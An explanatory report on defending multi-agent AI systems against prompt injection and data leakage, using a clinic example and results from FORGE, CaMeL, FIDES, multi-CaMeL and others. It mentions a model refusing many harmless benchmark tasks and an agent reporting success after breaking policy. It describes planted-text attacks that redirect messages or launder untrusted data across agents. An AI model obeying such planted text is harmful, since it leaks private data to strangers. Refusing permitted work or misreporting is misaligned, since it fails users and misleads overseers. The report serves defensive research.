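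An approved message can still carry private data in the wrong field. The coordinator could mention the prescription in the referral field, which rule 1 permits. A date field is safer because it accepts only dates, but an insurer sometimes needs a medical explanation in words. Provenance tracking could help by showing that part of the text came from a prescription.

### The work of writing policies

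Someone also has to describe every tool to the check, including what it returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the format of their results. For the others, a company has to write the description itself and update it whenever the tool changes.

A valid policy can also fail to match the rule a company intended. InfoQ's article describes a rule that allows changes on weekdays from nine to five UTC, but its sample policy checks the hour in New York. Software can detect rules that contradict each other, but it could detect this error only if someone had specified the intended time zone.

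Google's gateway reduces this risk with a trial mode, which records the calls the policy would have denied but lets them through. The clinic could run its rules this way for a few weeks to find ordinary requests they would wrongly block, and fix the rules before enforcing them. Private data could still leak during the trial, so the clinic should begin with invented patients or with calls that contain no medical details.

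The clinic can keep its policy short if its agents do only a few things. Four rules were enough for `send_message` because the agent writes to one insurer about one kind of request. A general assistant that may contact anyone about anything would need far more rules. Some companies will prefer to write rules in ordinary language and let a model interpret them, or to ask a person more often.

### When a shared gateway fails

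If every call passes through one gateway, its failure stops every agent. Michalak recommends running several copies of the gateway, or spreading the check across the proxies that connect a company's programs. Spreading the check limits how many agents one fault affects, but the company has to keep the rules the same on every proxy.

The company must also choose what happens when the check cannot reach a decision. A system that fails closed blocks the call, while one that fails open lets it through. In Google's walk-through, the check fails open after one second in trial mode, which is reasonable when the aim is only to observe. Michalak recommends an option to fail closed, especially in regulated industries.

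If the clinic's policy check fails closed, Maria Lind's approval might be delayed past Thursday unless the receptionist phones the insurer. If it fails open, her chart could go to a stranger, which nobody can undo. The check should therefore fail closed for any call that contains patient data, and the clinic should keep the insurer's phone number at reception.

InfoQ's article warns that teams will bypass a gateway that is slow or unpredictable. They can bypass it only if their agents still have credentials and another way onto the network, so the clinic should remove both before it relies on the gateway.

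Moving the credentials also makes the gateway a more valuable target. An attacker who took it over might get the credentials for every system behind it, while one who took over the messaging agent could misuse only that agent's permissions. The clinic can limit the damage by giving the gateway a separate, narrow credential for each system and by keeping the chart database's own access controls in place.

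## Should fixed rules or a model's judgement decide which calls pass?

The clinic's four rules for `send_message` check things a program can match exactly, such as an address or a field name. Other decisions depend on what a message means. Suppose the insurer's agent asks why physiotherapy did not help Maria Lind's knee, and the messaging agent drafts this answer: "She attended every session, but low mood made the home exercises hard to keep up." The sentence names no illness or drug, but someone at the insurer could easily guess that she has depression.

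A fixed rule can confirm that the message goes to the insurer, answers an open question and contains no word from a list of drugs and diagnoses, so it would let this message through. A language model that checks whether the text reveals a condition unrelated to the knee would probably flag "low mood". But it might instead pass the message on the grounds that the phrase answers the insurer's question, which is partly true, and then block a similar message the next day.

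A fixed rule works better than a model's judgement if the messaging agent tries to send the same answer to a stranger. An allowlist blocks the call whatever the message contains, but a model might approve it if text planted in the physiotherapist's letter had made the stranger look like one of the insurer's staff.

### The case for each side

Fixed rules give the same answer for the same input, so the clinic can test a rule before relying on it, and an auditor can later establish exactly why a call passed. Persuasive wording cannot get a call exempted from a rule. Rules outside the agent also catch mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that accept any correctly formatted call. If the company's policy exists only in the agent's prompt, an agent that breaks it by cancelling a non-refundable booking gets no error and may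 report success.

The case for a model is that nobody can list every paraphrase that hints at depression, and such paraphrases were common in the AgentLeak experiment. A model can also assess a request that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed rule has to either block or allow everything unfamiliar.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared fixed rules with a model's judgement on 300 actions, such as commands, file changes and web requests. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024. In a combined version, a block by the rules was final, and the stricter of the two verdicts applied to everything else. A false alarm is a safe action that the check did not allow outright, and a miss is a dangerous action that it let through, with or without a warning.

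| Check | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| Model alone | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| Rules and model | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The comparison favours the rules because Yang created both the rules and the 300 test cases. The rules also did well on 630 separately written cases, but only after Yang added rules for some of the cases they had originally missed. A newer model might judge better than DeepSeek-V3. In both sets, though, DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules and raised more false alarms.

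Yang traces many of these false alarms to missing context. The model flagged routine commands because it had no information about which of the company's systems were only for testing. In a small pilot, Yang consulted the model only when the rules were uncertain. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added only about 30% as many false alarms.

Some other comparisons also find that model judges can be overcautious. In *PROBE* (2026), a model checked 207 cases for breaches of four policies. It flagged 77% of them, while human reviewers found breaches in 20%. The model missed four real breaches and raised 121 false alarms. A second model, trained to provoke breaches, learned to get cases flagged by the judge instead. Flagged cases of one type rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed test confirmed none of them.

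*Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a model judge with a guard that routes each action through an editable tree of policies. Both had fixed rules on what each task allowed, and both stopped every attack. Agents completed 57 of 64 normal tasks with the model judge and 51 with the policy tree. The model judge took 4.8 seconds to review a typical task, while the tree took 1.3.

These averages are weak evidence of how well a learned filter would stop a determined attacker. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues note in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) that learned filters have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them.

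### Both kinds of check need the right facts

Sometimes neither the wording of a message nor a general rule is enough to decide whether a call should pass. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, but neither the file's name nor the request reveals this restriction.

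Wu and Gong tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 such cases, and each model broke the hidden policy in at least 54. A filter that looked only at content judged 68.8% of all the recorded runs correctly, compared with 93.0% for a check with access to the organisation's records of people, documents and permissions. The 93.0% was achieved under favourable conditions, because the researchers supplied complete and accurate records. At the clinic, such a record might show that the insurer's contract ended yesterday.

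The choice between fixed rules and a model's judgement may matter less when both have the same good facts. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave identical structured facts about 20 tool uses to a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. All three classified every case correctly. Twenty cases are too few to show that the methods are equally reliable, but the result suggests that a clinic should improve its records before choosing between them.

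Consistent rules can still be inaccurate, because a wrong rule gives the wrong answer every time it applies. In the same study, when the logical rules had to decide which of 16 tools to admit in the first place, their best accuracy was 88%.

### Languages for fixed rules

Companies can write fixed rules in ordinary code, but a dedicated policy language makes the rules easier to read, test and reuse. Three such languages come up often in work on agents.

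| Language | What a rule looks like | A rule for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Rego, used by the Open Policy Agent software | Conditions on structured data, such as a call and a list of partners | Allow the call if its address is on the partner list |
| Cedar, from Amazon | A statement that permits or forbids an action by someone on something | Permit the messaging agent to write to the insurer |
| Datalog, originally for databases | A statement that one fact follows from others | If a message draws on a prescription, it is sensitive |

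According to Palumbo and colleagues, systems such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar mostly decide on the basis of who is asking, which groups they belong to and what they want to use. Datalog is useful when a decision depends on a chain of events, because a rule can refer to itself:

```
Sensitive(e) :- ReadsPrescription(e).
Sensitive(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Sensitive(f).
Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Sensitive(a).
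```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line makes an event sensitive if it reads a prescription. The second makes an event sensitive if it depends on another sensitive event, through any number of steps. The third denies any sensitive message to an outsider. These rules would stop the "low mood" answer without interpreting its text, if the records agent had read the prescription and the system had recorded the connection. They would also stop a message with two harmless dates if the agent had read those dates alongside the prescription.

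### Rules in ordinary English

Google's semantic governance policies let a company write its rules in plain English and have a model interpret them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a rule can contain up to 5,000 characters and apply to one tool or to everything an agent does. The clinic could write "Tell the insurer only what it needs to assess the requested treatment," which no list of forbidden words could express as well.

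By default, the software also checks whether a proposed call matches what the user asked for, and it can deny a call even if the call breaks no written rule. This check might catch the request to send Maria Lind's chart to a second address. But the messaging agent gets its instructions from the coordinator, so the check could treat a tainted instruction as the user's request.

The software logs each verdict with a reason, which can help the clinic improve its wording during a trial run. The reason is weaker evidence for an auditor than a fixed rule, because a model wrote it and may decide differently next time. Google Cloud's guide gives no error rates.

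Fixed rules would suit most of Google's examples. One requires a particular delivery company for each region, and a sample log entry mentions the length of an order number. A program can check both exactly, without the 1,859 tokens that the evaluation in the sample log used. The clinic should use the plain-English rule only for the text of its answers and check addresses with the allowlist.

### Progent: a model writes the rules

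A model can also write fixed rules instead of judging calls. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The rules name the permitted tools and the values each may receive. For the receptionist's request, they might allow the agents to read one patient's chart and write to one insurer. Ordinary software enforces the rules and blocks any call they do not cover.

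Agents often learn during a task that they need another tool, so the model can propose changes to the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result could lead this update step to loosen the rules. It also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write by hand.

The current version of Progent addresses the first problem with a solver, a program that checks whether a new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. If the physiotherapist's letter tricked the model into proposing a second address, the solver would still detect the addition.

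Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and team chat while attackers plant text to misdirect them. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded there mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

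In these tests, the software approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection came from the narrow rules the model wrote. Progent would still allow the "low mood" answer, because its rules permit both the tool and the address, and the problem is in the free text.

### FORGE: rules that use an agent's history

Progent checks a call against the current rules but does not trace which earlier events led to it. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to trace those events with Datalog. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. These links can run from one agent to another.

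When an agent attempts a call, FORGE pauses it at a reference monitor, a policy enforcement point that every relevant call must pass through. The monitor collects facts about the call, the caller's verified identity and the linked history, waits until that history is up to date, and then applies the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if no rule does. The agent receives an explanation of any denial so that it can correct the call. The explanation is more helpful than the general error in Millstone and colleagues' design, but it can also hint at what the policy protects.

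FORGE guarantees that no call the policy denies will go ahead, provided that every relevant call reaches the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. It does not guarantee that the policy itself is correct. A model can translate a company's written policy into Datalog, but it may omit or invent conditions, so somebody has to compare the rules with the original before using them.

#### The experiments

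Palumbo and colleagues ran four sets of tests. The table compares agents that had only prompt instructions with agents that also had FORGE.

| Test | Instructions only | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text asks for a top-secret file: leaks in 5 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Five agents assess drug side effects: unauthorised database requests in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer service: tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
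| Retail customer service: tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: normal tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The rules made agents more successful at the customer-service tasks. When FORGE denied a forbidden booking or refund, the agent could often find the permitted action instead. In the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, the success rate rose by 31.1 percentage points. The gain was uneven, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it.

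On AgentDojo, agents completed about a quarter fewer tasks with the same approach than without it. A much simpler defence, in which a model chose a list of permitted tools for each request, let 3.1% of attacks succeed and 73.4% of normal tasks finish. Compared with this filter, FORGE prevented about two more attacks per 100 but also stopped about 11 more normal tasks per 100. That trade-off might be acceptable for bank transfers but not for meeting invitations. Agents completed far more normal tasks with FORGE than under a stricter policy from an earlier system, FIDES, which let them complete only 33.2%.

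The check itself took a median of less than a millisecond with 32 agents working at once. Retries after a denial take longer, and the drug assessments averaged 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it. Agents in both groups reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials.

#### Four agents in OpenClaw

The most relevant test for the clinic is a case study with OpenClaw, the personal assistant framework. One OpenClaw assistant may talk to its owner, the owner's manager and outside clients, using the same memory for all these conversations. When the manager asks about a meeting, the assistant could reveal a health problem mentioned in private.

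Palumbo and colleagues split the assistant of a user called Alex into four agents with separate memories. They allowed questions in four of the 12 possible directions between agents.

| Agent | Whom it talks to | Which agent it may question |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Alex | Projects |
| Manager | Alex's manager | Personal |
| Projects | The project team | Personal |
| Client | An outside client | Projects |

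FORGE checks both the question and the reply. When the manager asked whether Alex was free that week, a fixed rule allowed the manager agent to question the personal agent. The personal agent's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments, dinner with parents and stress over a failed pitch. A second rule covers the personal agent's replies to the other agents, and one of its conditions needs judgement. FORGE used a model to judge whether the text gave reasons for Alex's absence. The model found that it did, so FORGE blocked the reply.

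The personal agent then rewrote its reply using only the rejected text and the explanation of the denial. It could no longer see the private notes, so it could not add anything more from them. The new version listed the free and busy times without reasons, and FORGE delivered it.

In a second scenario, a client asked about an unreleased product. FORGE needed no model because a fixed rule required a vice-president's recorded approval, and no rewording could replace that approval.

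The case study shows how the parts fit together, but it reports no error rate for the model's check. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get past the check, and that nobody has established how often this would happen under attack. FORGE's guarantee covers only what happens after the model has answered, so it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct.

Even so, this is the best arrangement for the clinic's message. Fixed rules would limit who may receive it and which fields it may contain. A model would then check only whether the text reveals a condition unrelated to the treatment. It could block a message the rules allowed, but not approve one they rejected. If planted text fooled the model, Maria Lind's insurer might learn too much, but the rules would still prevent the message from going to a stranger.

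### Aegis: pattern matching with a person in reserve

Aegis (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) is simpler to install than FORGE because it needs no record of how events are connected. It extracts all the text from a tool call's inputs, including deeply nested text, and checks it against 22 patterns for known dangers. It then applies the company's own rules. Aegis allows low-risk calls, blocks those that break a rule, and holds other high-risk calls for a person to review.

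Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the researchers' test before they could run. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common database attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

The perfect score is less impressive because the attacks used known techniques from the categories that Aegis was built to detect. Only two of the 48 attacks involved sending data out. Aegis's pattern for this matches transfers of more than five kilobytes to an outside address, and its patterns for personal data match formats such as email addresses and social security numbers. The "low mood" answer is one short sentence that matches none of these patterns, so Aegis would probably allow it unless the clinic wrote its own rule.

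### When should a person decide?

A person can consider context that neither a rule nor a model has. The receptionist may know, for example, that Maria Lind has already told the insurer about her depression. But the receptionist may still decide wrongly if the information on her screen is incorrect or incomplete.

Aegis shows the reviewer the tool's name, its full inputs and the reasons for concern. The agent waits up to five minutes for the reviewer to click "Allow" or "Block". That information may be enough to judge a database command. To judge the tainted request, the receptionist would also need to see that the second address came from an outside letter and that the clinic had never written to it before.

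The agent also needs to know that a call was refused, or it may try again. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a travel-planning system handles this. When an operator rejects a database query, the system doesn't run it and adds the refusal to the text the model reads before its next step.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many harmless ones. The evidence from these systems is indirect, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues measured how carefully people read requests after seeing many of them. No attack on Progent succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission. Only 6% of policy changes added permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Shi and colleagues warn that users may still approve the wrong change.

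The number of review requests matters because the receptionist has to notice the harmful call among them. Suppose the clinic's agents make 1,000 harmless calls a day and one harmful call a month, and she reviews every alarm. With Aegis's false alarm rate, she would see about 12 needless requests a day, or about 240 in a month of 20 working days. With the 9% rate of Yang's combined check, she would see about 1,800 a month.

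The clinic should therefore ask the receptionist only about calls that are rare, hard to undo and within her knowledge. Of the four calls in the clinic's policy example, only the one sending the physiotherapist's letter qualifies. The insurer may need the letter, nobody can get it back once it is sent, and the receptionist can check its one page for anything besides the knee. Asking her about the full chart would only give her a chance to approve sending it by mistake.

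## Can protection follow data from one agent to the next?

The receptionist can check the physiotherapist's letter because it reaches her as a letter from outside. But suppose the records agent summarises the letter and the coordinator works the summary into an instruction. The messaging agent then receives a single text from the coordinator, with nothing to show which words came from the letter. Like other tainted messages, this one passes every check on who sent it.

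Restrictions can get lost in the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the permission correctly and still deliver the summary to someone else. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a summary may mix facts with approvals. For example, the receptionist's approval to send one letter could reach the messaging agent as "sending the records has been approved".

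### Labels that travel with the data

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, attaches labels to data, carries them over to anything derived from it, and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) applies this to AI agents, using two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label lists who could have written it.

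When an agent combines two values x and y into a new value z, the labels combine as follows:

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y, \qquad W_z = W_x \cup W_y$$

R is the set of permitted readers, and W is the set of possible writers. Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result.

| Value | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
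|---|---|---|
| x: treatment dates from the clinic's appointment system | Clinic, insurer | Clinic |
| y: the physiotherapist's letter | Clinic, physiotherapist | Physiotherapist |
| z: a summary of both | Clinic | Clinic, physiotherapist |

A simple flow rule allows an agent to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. Under this rule, the messaging agent may send the insurer the dates but not the summary, even if the summary contains nothing private. If the insurer needs the summary, someone with the authority to release it must do so deliberately.

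Another rule protects actions by letting an agent make an important call only if everything that led to the call came from trusted sources. Costa and colleagues point out that the flow rule alone would not stop prompt injection, because planted text could still cause the agent to send a message, though only to someone allowed to read its contents.

Labels are hard to carry through a language model. When a model has read ten documents, the software cannot determine which of them influenced a particular sentence, so the safe choice is to give the sentence the labels of all ten. But then the coordinator could no longer do anything important after reading one outside letter. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases, but that treating everything derived from outside data as untrusted could prevent much of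 an agent's useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified source, such as signed documentation, might justify a less restrictive label.

Software can also try to work out which inputs influenced an agent. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a tracker that looks for paraphrases, for influence on an agent's decisions, and for data that returns from memory in a later session. Across 400 test scenarios, it found these connections far more reliably than a tracker based on Costa and colleagues' system. It works offline, so it could help the clinic investigate a leak but would not block one.

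### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

A different approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In his design, a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model can use tools but never sees that text.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds a program and an interpreter to this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model, here called the planning model, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to send the insurer Maria Lind's treatment dates, the program might look like this:

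```python
letter = get_letter(patient="4471")
dates = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the first and last treatment dates", letter)
send_message(to="insurer", content=dates)
```

The planning model writes all three steps of the program before the interpreter opens the letter. The interpreter then runs the program, fetching the letter, giving it to the quarantined model, and storing the answer as `dates`. The planning model never receives the letter or the answer, so a line planted in the letter cannot add a second `send_message` to the program. It could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong dates.

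The interpreter also records that `dates` came from `letter`. This record matters more when a program takes an address from a document. In Willison's original design, planted text could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the privileged model would use it. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, so a policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

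The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting dates is easier than planning, so the clinic could extract them with a small quarantined model on its own computer and plan with a larger model from an outside provider. The provider would see the receptionist's request but not the letter.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that in a later rerun none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 normal tasks (30%). The rerun needed software to adapt CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have caused some of the failures.

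The policies are probably a large part of why CaMeL finishes fewer tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 37.5% of normal tasks, about half as many as with the checks off.

Garby and colleagues also found a gap in the interpreter's tracking. Suppose a program sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a patient takes an antidepressant. If she takes none, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the note unlabelled even though "no" reveals that she takes none. The researchers built an agent in a new programming language and used a proof checker to prove that the language tracks labels correctly. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and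 the attacker had changed the file. Labels cannot help much in such cases, because the user has told the agent to take instructions from the file.

### FIDES: hiding only what is necessary

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses a quarantined model, but its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. The planning model can read trusted results before choosing the next step. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

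When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask the quarantined model a question that allows only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. One word leaves almost no room for a planted instruction, so a policy can let the planning model act on it. Zhou and Zhang object that even a single word can do serious harm if the question is important enough. If the clinic's agent asked whether a letter approved the release of a chart, a "yes" could lead the agent to send the chart to a stranger.

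Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The task figures are averages over the benchmark's four settings (office work, travel, banking and team chat).

| Agent | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

These attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. But the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real clinic doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. The zero count therefore shows that the rules work with correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often a clinic's labels would be correct.

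Microsoft made FIDES available to developers in May 2026 by adding it to its Agent Framework, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### How data becomes an instruction

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built an example to show why a group of agents is not safe just because each one runs CaMeL.

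An orchestrator had a database agent and a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted instructions in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

The database agent stored its query result in a variable that its planning model never saw. The orchestrator also received the result in a variable, and its quarantined model wrote the summary. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into an instruction to the notification agent about what to send. The notification agent treated that instruction as its user's request, so its planning model read all of it, including the planted text.

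| Agent | What its planning model read | What the planted text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | Nothing |
| Database agent | A request for the applicants' records | Nothing |
| Notification agent | An instruction with the summary inside it | It added an email to the outside address |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, in which data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to another agent. The orchestrator's interpreter had recorded where the summary came from, but the notification agent received only plain text.

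An allowlist of addresses, like the clinic's fourth rule for `send_message`, would have blocked this email but not a planted action that needs no unusual address, such as cancelling Maria Lind's appointment.

Running CaMeL in each agent does stop some attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also rebuilt OMNI-LEAK, in which planted text makes a database agent open a private table. The attack failed in all five trials because it required the database agent itself to add a step to its plan, which CaMeL prevents.

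### Why protected agents rarely make a protected system

Control-flow integrity means that untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan derived from the user's request. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the policy has expired, phone the insurer; otherwise send the request". The insurer's reply may determine which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a third.

Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that this property almost never carries over from single agents to a group. They consider hierarchies, in which each agent except the top one has exactly one parent. A parent calls its child like a tool, and the child treats the parent as its user. They make two assumptions about what users can ask for:

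1. For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to use the tool and return the result.
2. For any two of an agent's tools, some request leads it to use one and then pass something based on the result to the other. A child agent counts as a tool here, and the two tools may be the same.

Two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data are enough for some request to make an agent's plan depend on that data. If the agent with the tool has a child, some request makes it use the tool and then give the child an instruction based on the result. If it has no child, it must have a parent, and some request makes the parent call the agent, receive the untrusted data, and call the agent again with an instruction based on that data.

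The assumptions are reasonable for general assistants, which people use because they can pass results from one tool to another, but less so for narrow systems. If the clinic's coordinator could only send its messaging agent a form with two date fields, the second assumption would fail because the coordinator could not write an instruction based on the letter. The proof also shows only that some request creates the opening. An attacker would still need a user to make such a request, planted text that works, and a receiving agent with a useful tool.

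### multi-CaMeL: separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to a child agent into two parts. At the clinic, the coordinator's call might look like this:

```python
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the insurer the treatment dates provided.",
    variables={"dates": dates}
)
```

The messaging agent's planning model receives `message` but not the contents of `variables`. Its program can fetch the dates when it runs and put them in the outgoing message.

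The interpreter does not allow the text in `message` to depend on the output of any tool, so the coordinator cannot insert the dates or any part of the letter there. It also keeps each variable's label when the variable moves to another agent, so a rule about who may read the dates can still apply when the messaging agent sends them.

Every planning model now reads only trusted text, so every agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Together, the plans form one large plan that goes back to the user's request, which gives the whole system control-flow integrity. But this guarantee holds only if the interpreter catches every dependency, and multi-CaMeL inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

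Untrusted data can also still determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates such attacks, called branch steering, on agents that operate a computer. If the clinic's plan contained the step "if the insurer says the policy has expired, cancel the scan", a false reply would cancel the scan without breaking control-flow integrity. It would be safer for that branch to notify the receptionist instead.

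### The tests on five models

To measure security, the researchers converted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools in each of its four settings among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, went to an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. The models completed an average of 68% of the 97 normal tasks in both versions. The researchers then tested each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack in each of three set-ups: without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

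| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With individual CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Individual CaMeL accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all on two older models, and the confidence intervals for the two protected set-ups overlap for every model. These rates alone would be a poor reason to adopt multi-CaMeL. Better reasons are the working counterexample, the proof, and the fact that all the remaining attacks used boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks were created before anyone had described this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it could target it.

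The researchers measured how the protection affected task completion on MultiAgentDojo's normal tasks and on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four other agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
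| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Fable 5 scored low on MultiAgentDojo because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps having recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks left after the researchers removed the refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

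Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in task completion from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for AssetOpsBench, where the drop averaged 3.2 percentage points, and for Fable 5. On MultiAgentDojo, it averaged almost nine points, which means that agents completed about a fifth fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of tasks with multi-CaMeL and 86.6% without any protection, although none of the benchmark's attacks worked on it even without protection. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

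Most failures occurred because an agent had to finalize its plan before it saw any data, and the data then required a step that the plan did not contain. The clinic would have this problem whenever the insurer asked an unexpected question. The coordinator could pass the question to the records agent as a variable, but the records agent's planning model could not read it, so it could not determine which part of the chart to fetch.

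Parent agents also accepted data that didn't quite match their requests. When a child agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the parent's program continued running. At the clinic, the insurer might receive treatment dates for the wrong knee.

A planning model also needs the format of a tool's results before it receives any, so the researchers added this information, which few public MCP tools supply, to every tool description.

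The tests used no data-flow policies because Peters-Gill and colleagues wanted to test control flow alone, and their results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. Without such policies, multi-CaMeL would let the messaging agent send Maria Lind's prescription to the insurer if the original plan included the wrong field. Adding policies would prevent this but would probably reduce the number of completed tasks further, as it did in Garby and colleagues' rerun of CaMeL.

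### Agents with different owners

In the tests, the same researchers ran every agent and interpreter, whereas the clinic and the insurer each run their own. Multi-CaMeL's hierarchy does not fit them well. A child agent trusts its parent's instructions, but the insurer has no reason to treat a message from the clinic as a request from its own user. Agents with different owners may also contact each other in both directions, with no agent above them both. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such networks to future work.

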